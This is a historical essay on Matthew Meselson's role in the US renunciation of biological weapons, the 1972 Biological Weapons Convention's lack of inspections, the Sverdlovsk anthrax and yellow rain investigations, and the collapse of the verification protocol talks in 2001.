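# Matthew Meselson, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and its missing verification regime

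## How biological weapons were banned without inspections, 1963 to 1975

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a 1972 treaty under which more than 180 states have promised never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological and toxin weapons. Biological weapons spread living agents, such as bacteria and viruses, to cause disease in people, animals or crops. Toxin weapons use the poisons that living things produce. The BWC was the first treaty after the Second World War to outlaw a whole class of weapons. It has no inspectors, and its parties have never agreed on a system of verification, meaning set procedures for checking one another's compliance.

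Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, became known in 1958 for an experiment with Franklin Stahl that showed how DNA copies itself. From 1963 he also advised the US government on chemical and biological weapons, and he did as much as any scientist to persuade it to give up the biological ones.

Under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states agreed not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war. The Protocol belongs to the laws of war and, as The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) notes, did not in itself limit the acquisition or stockpiling of such weapons. A government could stockpile anthrax without violating the Protocol as long as it never used it in war. The BWC goes further by banning possession, which aims to leave no weapons to use. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) therefore calls it "a true disarmament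 treaty". A ban on possession is also harder to check than a ban on use, because an attack leaves sick people behind, while a stockpile may leave no trace outside the building that holds it.

### The argument from cheapness

In the summer of 1963 the young US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired six academics and assigned one of them, Meselson, to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about the subject and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. The CIA could tell him little about other countries' programmes, so he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, to learn about the American one. He describes the visit in the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019). His guide, an immunologist named Leroy Fothergill, showed him a seven-storey building with false windows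 and said it housed a big fermenter for making anthrax. When Meselson asked why the country wanted anthrax, Fothergill said biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones.

Meselson thought this was backwards. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and almost no other country could, so it benefited from weapons of mass destruction staying expensive. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, another interview, he compares the Army's plan to making hydrogen bombs for a dollar apiece. A country that pioneered such a weapon would be paying for research that every poorer rival could use. The argument relied only on American self-interest, so officials could accept it without being pacifists or trusting the Soviet Union. Meselson believed that any reasonable official would.

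The technical facts mostly support him. Meselson and colleagues later wrote that, weight for weight, some infectious agents could in theory approach the killing power of a thermonuclear warhead. Making reliable weapons was still a large industrial undertaking. A single American plant for bacterial agents, at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, started with 858 workers and needed two million gallons of water a day. But cruder weapons, less dependable and still very dangerous, were within reach of many states and even of terrorists. An American programme would not have given them a finished arsenal, but it could have shown them that such weapons worked.

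Meselson had other motives. He disliked seeing his own science used for weapons, and he feared covert warfare by disease that would have no clear beginning or end.

It took Meselson six years to get a hearing. He put these arguments to McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who had hired him at Harvard. Bundy assured him that biological weapons would stay out of the war plans, but development continued. In 1966 Meselson helped organise a petition to Johnson, which over 5,000 scientists signed, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). Johnson did not reply publicly and changed nothing.

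Richard Nixon won the 1968 election and chose Henry Kissinger as his national security adviser. Kissinger and Meselson had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard, ate in the same lunch room and met at Kissinger's monthly seminar on arms control. Soon after the appointment they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

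Meselson planned the rest step by step on a yellow pad, as he would a laboratory experiment. Only the president could end the programme, and presidents seldom overrule all their advisers, so he called on the senior officials who would advise Nixon and on the people just below them. He crammed the science of aerosols and pathogens until he could beat the programme's defenders in public argument, a tactic he later called slightly underhand. In Congress he started with the young legislative assistants, who were easy to see and always wanted material for their employers, and he came to know William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright had him testify in closed session on 30 April 1969, and newspapers reported the declassified transcript. Howard Simons of the *Washington Post* listed about 30 science journalists who needed a story every week, and Meselson set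 out to speak to all of them.

Meselson reasoned that a useful paper for Kissinger would make the best case for and against each option in very few pages, because a president has to choose among them. His first, a 13-page paper on the United States and the Geneva Protocol, dates from September 1969, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. The United States had signed the Protocol in 1925 but had not ratified it. Meselson wanted the country to join and to stop making biological weapons, because it could hardly demand that others stop while it still made them.

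### Nixon's two decisions

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return and did not wait for a treaty, which states normally negotiate before they disarm. He also backed a British proposal for an international ban and promised to resubmit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate.

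Nixon had overlooked toxins. When a reporter raised them at the press briefing, Kissinger had to ask what they were, according to Meselson. Botulinum toxin, for example, is a chemical produced by a bacterium, but a chemist might in principle make such a substance without any organism. Nixon had just given up toxins if they counted as biological weapons, but the Army could keep them if they counted as chemical weapons. The *New York Times* soon reported the dispute within the government. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department guide to declassified records, lists a Pentagon paper written in response.

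Kissinger gave Nixon a paper with three boxes, one for each option on toxins. The first was to renounce all toxins, which the State Department wanted. The second was to renounce toxins taken from living organisms but keep the right to those that chemists synthesised. Meselson remembers this as the position of the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and as Kissinger's own recommendation. The third, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred, was to renounce none.

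In his January 1970 paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", Meselson argued for giving up all toxin weapons. He wrote that it made little sense to let the legality of a weapon depend on who had made it. He normally kept politics out of such papers, but this one included a section on the authority and credibility of the president. In it he repeated a question from a *Washington Post* editorial about how Nixon could renounce one dreadful disease only to embrace botulism. Nixon read the paper at Key Biscayne in Florida, set aside Kissinger's advice and chose complete renunciation, which the White House announced in February 1970. Kissinger said afterwards, again by Meselson's account, that the section on credibility was the only part that had mattered to the president.

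That story depends on what Meselson, in old age, remembered Kissinger telling him and their mutual friend Paul Doty, and its details vary. In one interview he says the editorial contrasted botulism with typhoid, and in the other with nerve gas. The archive confirms that the paper and the editorial existed, and Nixon did choose the option that Meselson recommended, but Meselson's account is the only evidence here for Nixon's motive. It is still believable that Nixon decided on appearances, because he was giving up almost nothing militarily. Meselson and colleagues give an estimate of some 300 tons of botulinum toxin weapons for an attack on 100 square kilometres, assuming that anyone could keep the toxin stable. No country was known to have a toxin weapon that could compete with the chemical weapons already in stock.

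The larger decision of November 1969 had more causes, and Meselson's influence on it is harder to isolate. One cause he cites is the indifference of the armed services. The Army's weapons developers needed a service to buy what they invented, and he recalls that none was keen. The Air Force could not calculate how many aircraft a given effect would require, the Army worried about infecting its own soldiers, and the Navy wanted clean ships. But this indifference can be overstated. Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons specialist, wrote in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when Nixon stopped it. The Army held stocks of the agents of tularemia, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Earle Wheeler, defended the programme to the end.

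Public alarm mattered too. In 1968 nerve agent escaped from an Army test in Utah and some 3,000 sheep died. An NBC documentary covered the subject in February 1969, and in July the press revealed an accident with American chemical weapons on Okinawa. Congress, which had known almost nothing of these programmes, began to demand reports. Laird had asked for a full review by the National Security Council on 30 April, the day Meselson testified to the Senate, so the testimony cannot have prompted the request.

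The scientists' arguments influenced the review. The president's science advisers, including Meselson, reported that biological weapons were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to act, and therefore of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's systems analysts largely agreed. When the Council met on 18 November, Wheeler was nearly alone in disagreeing, and Nixon remarked on the importance of public relations.

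Historians divide the credit differently. Tucker stresses both television and the scientists, while James Revill points to international pressure and Nixon's wish to draw attention away from Vietnam. The scientists' advocacy was probably necessary but not sufficient. Many of the same people backed the 1966 petition, which achieved nothing because no scandal had yet forced the White House to address the question. By 1969 the president needed an answer, and the scientists could assure him that the popular answer was also militarily safe. Meselson himself told the Future of Life Institute that no one person could have done it.

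### From the British draft to the treaty

Britain submitted its draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 10 July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. Until then, most governments had treated chemical and biological weapons as one problem. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, separated them because he expected faster progress on biological weapons. He told Parliament that day that the draft would ban their use, production and possession (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*).

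For almost two years the Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, a position that many non-aligned countries shared. On 30 March 1971 it dropped this demand and tabled a draft that covered only biological and toxin weapons. William Rogers, the US secretary of state, told Nixon that Moscow had moved from propaganda to serious negotiation. The treaty appealed to Washington because it would bind other countries to a policy that the United States had already adopted alone. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) records that the Americans and the Soviet bloc submitted identical texts on 5 August. Britain refused to sponsor the draft, according to a headline in the press catalogue CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, and within days it proposed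 changes together with Canada. Both countries joined the sponsors of the final version in September. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

Article I bans parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes, or equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion, meaning that the purpose of an activity decides whether it is legal. A vaccine maker may grow anthrax bacteria, and a defence laboratory may keep a small sample to test gas masks. Keeping tons of the same bacteria, with no medical or protective use to justify the amount, would break the treaty. According to NTI, a nonproliferation organisation, the British draft already used this approach. Because the rule does not rely on a list of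 forbidden germs, it has the great merit of covering agents nobody has yet invented. But an inspector who found a dangerous microbe in a laboratory would not know from that alone whether anyone had done wrong.

Two short articles of the convention deal with suspected violations. Under Article V, the parties agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Under Article VI, a party that believes another is cheating may complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties agree to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself. For everything else, states have to rely on national means of verification, meaning their own intelligence services.

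### Who left the inspections out

Gary Samore, who worked on the treaty in the White House in the late 1990s, blames the Soviet Union for its lack of inspections. In *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty* (2021), Samore writes that the original British proposal required states to declare relevant facilities and open them to international inspectors. The Soviet Union would accept a treaty only without those provisions, so Britain and the United States dropped them to get it to join.

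According to Meselson and colleagues, however, the British draft never contained such a system. It would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of biological weapons, while complaints about production or stockpiling would have gone to the Security Council. The United States sought nothing stronger. It had already concluded that it was better off without the weapons whatever other countries did, and it knew that negotiating inspections would take a long time. The Soviet Union did not seek inspections either, since it generally preferred national means of verification. Sweden and others asked for stronger measures but did not get them.

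The records from the time favour Meselson on the main point. Eleven days after tabling the draft, Mulley was asked in Parliament whether its third article could allow action before a complaint as well as after one. He replied, in Hansard (1969), that the nature of these weapons made it impossible for any prior inspection to guarantee that nobody was making them illicitly. So the British minister had dismissed routine inspections well before the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate on biological weapons alone. In a declassified memorandum to Nixon, *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, Kissinger (1971) reported that neither the British nor the Soviet draft then on the table provided for on-site verification. Samore dates the proposal he describes to 1968, and Britain did circulate an earlier working paper that year. Whatever that paper contained, the draft treaty had no inspections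 by July 1969, so Moscow could not have removed them from it.

Some evidence supports Samore's version. The Soviet redraft left out the British ban on use and, with it, the complaints procedure that ran through the Secretary-General. Joseph Godber, a British minister, named these as the main differences between the two texts when he answered questions in Parliament (Hansard, 1971). The complaints procedure was the only route to an investigation that did not depend on the Security Council. Britain spent most of 1971 trying to get the question of use back into the text, but the Americans did not press the issue. Kissinger told Nixon that a clause on use was unnecessary because a state without the weapons could not use them.

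His memorandum also gives a reason that Meselson and his co-authors do not. To be effective, Kissinger wrote, on-site verification would have to be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". American agencies did not want foreign inspectors in their laboratories any more than the Soviets did. The agencies judged a complaints procedure to be the only attainable system "and hence adequate for these particular weapons". A weak check is adequate only if a country would gain little by cheating, and the agencies thought the gain would be small because they doubted that biological weapons were useful. They assumed that Moscow, which was keeping a secret weapons programme, shared this view.

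Given its general attitude at the time, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused inspectors even if Washington had insisted on them. But Washington did not insist, and leaving out inspections was a choice that suited both governments.

### Tear gas, herbicides and the Senate

The treaty could not take effect until 22 governments had ratified it, including its three depositaries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. American ratification became linked to the Geneva Protocol, which was itself linked to the war in Vietnam.

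American forces in Vietnam were using tear gas, and herbicides such as Agent Orange to strip forests and destroy crops. The Soviet Union and many other countries held that the Geneva Protocol forbade both in war. Nixon's government wanted to join the Protocol without accepting that reading. The draft directive published as the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum* (1969) already included a plan to attach an American interpretation, and in 1971 Kissinger told Nixon that US negotiators would firmly reject any clause of the Soviet BWC draft that implied the wider reading. Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate in 1970, but Fulbright's committee would not approve it on those terms. Although nobody in the dispute was defending biological weapons, the committee also held back the BWC, which Nixon submitted in August 1972, until it had resolved the disagreement over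 tear gas and herbicides.

The end of the American war in Vietnam made a compromise possible. In December 1974 President Gerald Ford's administration kept its legal interpretation but renounced, as a matter of national policy, the first use of herbicides and tear gas in war, with two exceptions. American forces could still use herbicides to clear vegetation in and around their bases, and tear gas in defensive operations to save lives. The Senate approved both treaties on 16 December without a dissenting vote, and Ford ratified them in January 1975, almost fifty years after the United States had signed the Protocol. The BWC entered into force on 26 March 1975.

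## The case for a ban without inspections, and the Soviet violation

The Soviet Union was already breaking the BWC when it came into force. Meselson investigated part of that violation. He has long wanted inspections added to the treaty, but he still thinks the ban was worth having without them.

### How an unchecked promise could restrain a government

Meselson told Statecraft that the rate-limiting step for biological weapons is a decision in somebody's mind to have them. In chemistry, the rate-limiting step is the slowest in a series of reactions and sets the pace for the whole series. Because crude weapons are cheap, outsiders have few chances to stop a government once it has decided. So if a treaty does any good, it does most of it while officials are still deciding.

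Meselson illustrates this with a story he heard from an unnamed Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the later chemical weapons treaty. A committee is discussing whether to start a biological weapons programme. The military members are in favour, since nobody can inspect. Then someone from the foreign ministry asks what happens if other countries find out. In the version Meselson tells in dig.watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson* (2025), this official adds that his ministry would have to deal with the scandal, and that the money could buy something almost as good. Because there is a treaty, he can object that the programme would damage work for which his ministry is responsible, where otherwise he could offer little more than his own distaste.

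Exposure would hurt because it would show that the head of state had lied. Meselson's example is the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. President Eisenhower's government said it was a weather plane, and Moscow then produced the captured pilot. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told Meselson that the episode broke the president, who had hoped to end the Cold War and could no longer expect Khrushchev to believe him.

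Meselson told the Future of Life Institute that people who dismiss verification usually misunderstand its purpose. He said it depends on a continuing effort to look, with a heavy penalty for even one discovery, and that nobody expects to find every missile in Russia. He credits the idea to people who worked on nuclear treaties, such as Douglas MacEachin of the CIA. It suits the BWC particularly well because the ban is total. A single germ weapons plant is a violation, whereas finding one missile would not prove a violation of a treaty that allows each side a thousand.

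If a state gains G by cheating, has a chance p of being detected, and loses C if exposed, then cheating is worth G − pC on average. A state that calculates this way holds back when pC is greater than G. The formula is not Meselson's, and he told Statecraft that he had never written about deterrence, only about not having the weapons in the first place, but his claims fit it. The treaty raises C because a state that cheats can be shown to have broken its word, whereas a state without treaty obligations could only be embarrassed. The chance of detection, p, comes from spies and informers. G is small if the weapons have little military use, as American officials believed when they accepted a treaty without inspections.

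Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 20 secret sites, each with an independent 5% risk of discovery. The chance that all 20 stay hidden is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one is discovered is about 64%. A state with a single site runs only a 5% risk. The penalty for exposure would therefore have to be about 1.6 times the gain from cheating to deter the first state, and 20 times the gain to deter the second.

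These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real weakness in the argument. A useful missile force needs many missiles, whereas a dangerous biological programme might need only one building, so the argument becomes weaker as the programme gets smaller. It also assumes that the sites are independent. If they share a security service and a cover story, they will tend to stay hidden together, and the chance of finding at least one falls from 64% towards 5%.

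Meselson also uses the committee story to argue for inspections. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain* (2019), he imagines the same meeting under a treaty with no inspection clause. When the cautious official warns that other countries might find the programme, a colleague answers that they have no right to come and look. The BWC's lack of inspections therefore weakens the official's objection. Meselson's reasoning implies that an unverified ban is better than no ban but clearly worse than a verified one.

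### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its programme even though it should have been one of the easier states to deter. The programme had many sites and many people who might reveal it, and Soviet leaders were negotiating with Washington over nuclear weapons, which mattered more to them.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects declassified American records for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. One of them, a memorandum of September 1992, summarises accounts from former participants. They said that the Soviet Union began using genetic engineering to improve its biological weapons in the early 1970s. At about the same time, it moved weapons research into civilian institutes and founded new ones, all under a special directorate called Biopreparat. This made the work look innocent, which is useful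 under a treaty that judges an activity by its purpose. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took over production after 1979, had an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. No vaccine programme could explain that much anthrax, but American officials did not see the plant until 1995.

Insiders exposed the Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy director of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. Their information showed that American accusations in the 1980s, which many people had thought exaggerated, had understated the problem. In February 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin told President George Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty.

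Informers revealed the violation, as one would expect from Meselson's argument, but not until 1989. By the time Russia confessed, the Soviet state had collapsed and most of the leaders who chose to cheat were dead or out of office. A penalty that comes so late is unlikely to worry leaders who are deciding whether to cheat.

The CIA already suspected a site in the city of Sverdlovsk when Meselson visited the agency in 1963, and German intelligence had listed a military microbiology laboratory there during the Second World War. The delay arose because American agencies lacked proof of what went on inside. The p in the inequality is the chance of finding a site multiplied by the chance of convincing others that it breaks the treaty, and for the Soviet Union the second chance was smaller.

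Why Moscow signed the treaty and then cheated is still largely a matter of inference. It may have thought Washington was cheating too. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their work better. This is plausible, since people at Fort Detrick had reasoned similarly. Meselson recalls them arguing that the United States needed biological weapons because the Russians were going to have them. But the scientists' beliefs do not show why their leaders acted, since people who work on a forbidden weapon have an obvious motive to think the enemy has it too, as do their superiors to tell them so.

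If the belief was even partly sincere, it is a reason against an unverified ban that the deterrence argument does not address. The United States had in fact stopped, but it had no agreed way to prove this to Moscow. Besides catching violators, inspections can reassure the rivals of a state that complies. A government that thinks its rival is armed will see more reason to arm itself.

The Soviet record also raises doubts about the committee story. Meselson presents it only as something he can imagine, based on what the diplomat told him. He also says that the man in charge of the Soviet weapons plants sat on the commission that distributed the money. If a foreign ministry official did object there, he was overruled. Yeltsin's account suggests that such officials may not even have known enough to object. He said that the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, ordered the production facilities at Sverdlovsk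 shut after the accident there, but that the laboratories moved to another region. He also said that experts had tried to hide the programme from him when he was president. Yeltsin had reason to blame others, but secrecy of this kind would defeat any restraint that depends on a sceptic objecting in committee.

Iraq is the other well-known case. It signed the BWC in 1972 but had not ratified it when it built biological weapons in the 1980s, so it was less firmly bound than the Soviet Union. It ratified in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, and admitted in 1995 that it had made the weapons. By then UN inspectors were working there under the ceasefire terms, with powers that the BWC does not provide.

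The treaty may have restrained other governments despite the two violations. A government that considered biological weapons and decided against them would have little reason to announce it, so most successes would go unseen. When Statecraft asked Meselson whether more countries would have built such weapons without the BWC, he called it a very difficult question.

### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million near the Ural mountains that was closed to foreigners. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but people can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or, rarely, breathing in spores. The argument that followed was about which of these had caused the outbreak.

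A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first brief report that October. After more reports appeared in early 1980, Wampler and Blanton write, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. In a memorandum from about 1980, the CIA called the evidence for a weapons accident circumstantial but compelling. On 24 March 1980 the Soviet news agency Tass replied that people had eaten tainted meat, and that Washington was trying to cast doubt on the treaty.

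The CIA asked Meselson to help assess the evidence. Its working group concluded that an airborne release was "probable", the middle grade on a scale from possible to confirmed. Meselson was not convinced. People had kept falling ill for six weeks, but a cloud passes only once, and according to textbooks inhaled anthrax caused symptoms within about a week. Contaminated meat kept in refrigerators could infect people for much longer. He had also worked out from Soviet journals that the villages where animals had died lay in a line, which was consistent with spread by wind. But a main road ran the same way, and traders could have sold the meat along it. In April 1980 he wrote that somebody had to go there and investigate.

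Moscow kept Meselson out for twelve years. He nearly obtained an invitation in 1983, but the offer lapsed after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In 1986 he was allowed to meet doctors in Moscow who had treated the victims, and in 1988 he arranged for Soviet physicians to present their case in the United States. They described 96 patients, of whom 64 had died; 79 had the intestinal form of the disease and 17 the skin form. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

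This drew a lot of criticism. State Department officials had already complained in 1986 that he was not asking the Soviets "tough questions". The CIA subtitled its 1988 report on the meat story "The Deception Continues". Others called him a Soviet apologist. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he replies that his 1988 article only reported what the Russians had told him, and that he should have made clear that he did not necessarily believe it. But his statements in 1988 and 1989 were his own judgements, which weakens this defence. He never stopped asking for an on-site investigation, though. His mistake was to put so much trust in a consistent story from a government that would not let anyone check it.

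Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Meselson's team visited the city that June and again in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes their work.

Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, the team started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and the notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist and Meselson's wife, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their relatives. The most useful question was where each person had been during the day. The team ended up with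 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

The victims' homes were scattered over the southern part of the city, but of the 66 people whose home and workplace the team could establish, 57 had spent their days in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge. Three more lived in the strip. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

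Army reservists' training schedules and weather records dated the release to Monday 2 April. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military classes inside it that began that day. The first known victim fell ill on 4 April. Between those two dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and it rarely did so again that month. Tainted meat could hardly explain why the cases depended on where people were that day. Old experiments on monkeys, which researchers had largely overlooked, also showed that inhaled anthrax could take many weeks to cause illness, which removed Meselson's main objection.

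Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the military site on that day. They did not conclude that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC, because the treaty allows defensive research and a defensive laboratory can also leak. They estimated that the amount released could have been very small. American weapons specialists thought it must have been far larger, and one of them, William Patrick, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the figure. The map showed the anthrax's source but not its purpose, which insiders established. Alibek said that Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale, and others from the programme blamed maintenance workers who had failed to replace a filter. Official denials continued, and in 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, told an interviewer that his own computer analysis had pointed to sabotage intended to discredit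 the site.

### Yellow rain

In the early 1980s the United States made a second accusation, saying that the Soviet Union had supplied its allies with mycotoxins (poisons made by moulds) and that these had killed thousands of people in Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam. It made related charges about Afghanistan. Hmong refugees from Laos described a "yellow rain" that fell from aircraft and made people ill, and a Minnesota laboratory reported finding the toxins in samples.

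British analysts noticed that the yellow spots contained pollen. Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee biologist, went to Thailand and laid sheets of white paper in forest clearings, which were later spattered with yellow. Bees in the region fly out in large numbers and defecate together. Pollen from the refugees' samples lacked its protein, as it would after passing through a bee. Meselson told the Future of Life Institute that the US Army had tested at least 80 samples and the British at least 60 without finding any toxin. The Minnesota laboratory also made the toxins, and he cites an internal Defense Intelligence Agency report that blamed contamination for its results. An American team then spent more than a year in the area and could not find one refugee who would tell the same story twice.

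Most of this comes from Meselson, a leading party to the dispute. Bee droppings also account for the spots better than the deaths. Meselson answers that the Hmong were being shot and bombed with napalm, but not poisoned. The case against the charge is still strong, and Wampler and Blanton also call the charge unsubstantiated. The US government was slow to drop it. Meselson and colleagues noted in 1991 that the White House had repeated both accusations that February, although the government's own unpublished studies had done much to discredit the one about toxins. According to Meselson, by 2019 the government had said that it might have been wrong but had never said that its critics were right.

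The Sverdlovsk charge was true, but many scientists doubted it for more than a decade. For about as long, the government maintained the yellow rain charge, which was probably false. Both charges came from the same agencies in the same years, and an outsider had no good way to tell which to believe. Wampler and Blanton suggest that the weakness of the toxin evidence made Meselson more sceptical about the anthrax charge. If so, the yellow rain charge made the real Soviet violation easier to deny.

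An agreed procedure for investigating would have helped with both Sverdlovsk and yellow rain. At Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union controlled the evidence and kept foreign investigators away. Once Russia relented, a small team using a questionnaire and airport weather records established where the anthrax had come from in two visits. With yellow rain, anyone could visit the refugee camps in Thailand, but the United States, which had made the accusation, chose which laboratory results to rely on and did not have to defend them before anyone neutral. Since 1987 the UN Secretary-General has been able to send experts to investigate reports that chemical, biological or toxin weapons have been used, which would cover another case like yellow rain. A complaint about a suspected weapons plant like Compound 19 still has to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

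## The dispute over adding inspections, and the collapse of the talks in 2001

Meselson tried to close this gap mainly through the Harvard Sussex Program, which he ran with Julian Perry Robinson of the University of Sussex. It began formally in 1990, after the two men had worked together for twenty years, according to the Meselson Archive's *Harvard-Sussex Program*. Robinson was known for his close analyses of weapons and of reports of their use. The Nation's *The Fight to Ban Chemical Warfare Helped Us Battle Covid-19* calls their archive the most important independent one of its kind. They also edited a quarterly bulletin, which they started in 1988 and which ran to 87 issues of about 50 pages each.

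The programme also drafted a treaty that would make it an international crime for anyone, including a head of state, to order or knowingly help with the making or use of biological or chemical weapons. A country that found a suspect on its territory would have to prosecute or extradite that person. Officials who decided to make or use such weapons would then risk prosecution if they were exposed, whereas without the treaty they might leave their successors to deal with the scandal. Governments have not adopted the draft.

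### Checking openness instead of intent

In 1986 the parties to the BWC agreed to make yearly declarations about certain laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, known as confidence-building measures. Meselson and colleagues reported that by 1991 nearly 40 of the more than 100 parties had submitted any. A state with nothing to declare did not have to say so, so a missing declaration was hard to interpret. The rules covered laboratories with the highest level of containment, and those one level down if they specialised in biological defence. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, apparently fell outside them, as did the military site in Sverdlovsk, though the Soviet Union listed that one anyway. Nobody checked the declarations. The Soviet Union declared eight centres with the highest containment and described none of them as military, but it was hiding weapons research in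 civilian institutes at the time.

Meselson and colleagues wanted states to declare every site that specialised in biological defence, and every site with containment units that did any defence work. Each declared site would list its staff's publications and do no secret work. Any party could demand a challenge inspection at short notice, with no right of refusal, although the group advised waiting until negotiators had settled the same idea for chemical weapons. They also proposed that countries exchange safety officers, administrators and working scientists, with the scientists bringing their families and staying for long periods.

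Legality under the BWC depends on purpose, which an inspector cannot see. Secrecy is easier to observe, because a visitor can ask to enter any room and talk to any employee, and will notice a refusal. A weapons programme cannot survive that kind of access, so a site that allows it is probably innocent. For this reason, Meselson and his co-authors liked the idea of foreign safety officers working in laboratories. A safety officer has to know what goes on in every part of a laboratory, and would learn it in the course of an ordinary job.

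One weakness of the idea is that it covers only declared sites, so challenge inspections are needed for the others. Another is that governments would have to reveal secrets they may have good reason to keep, such as which germs would defeat their vaccines. Meselson and his colleagues accepted that their case depended on openness in defence research being worth more over time than secrecy, but the United States never agreed that it was.

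### From 21 measures to one draft

Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to its biological weapons, and the BWC's parties set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification. VEREX assessed 21 possible measures and reported in September 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the treaty, although some of the technology was not ready. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol.

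The Ad Hoc Group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", in which delegations put square brackets around any words they disputed. In *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) counted 1,222 left brackets and 1,221 right brackets in the last version. Delegations disagreed about more than inspections. Iran, India and Pakistan wanted to abolish the export controls of the Australia Group, a group of mostly Western states that limits trade in equipment useful for biological weapons. Russia wanted to define the treaty's terms and set permitted quantities of germs, which Western delegations feared would narrow the ban.

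In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced the disputed passages with compromises of his own. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, describe what states would have had to declare. Each state would first declare any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date the BWC took effect for it, and any defensive programme from the previous ten years. Every year it would then declare its current defence programme, its laboratories with the highest containment, certain production plants and certain work with listed germs. Laboratories one containment level down would have to be declared only if they were larger than 100 square metres and had made vaccines or similar products, or had genetically modified a listed germ.

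The text provided for a new international organisation that would send inspectors on "transparency visits" to declared sites chosen at random. It could also arrange clarification visits to resolve questions about a declaration. Inspectors could not take samples on either kind of visit, and the host government would control what they saw. For serious suspicions, the organisation could conduct a challenge investigation, either at a suspect facility or in the field, where someone might have used a weapon. A majority of its 51-member council could block a request for such an investigation.

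### The American rejection

The final session opened on 23 July 2001. In the first two days, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported finishing the protocol based on Tóth's text. On the third day, the United States rejected the text. According to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, governments knew that Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the whole form of the negotiations as well.

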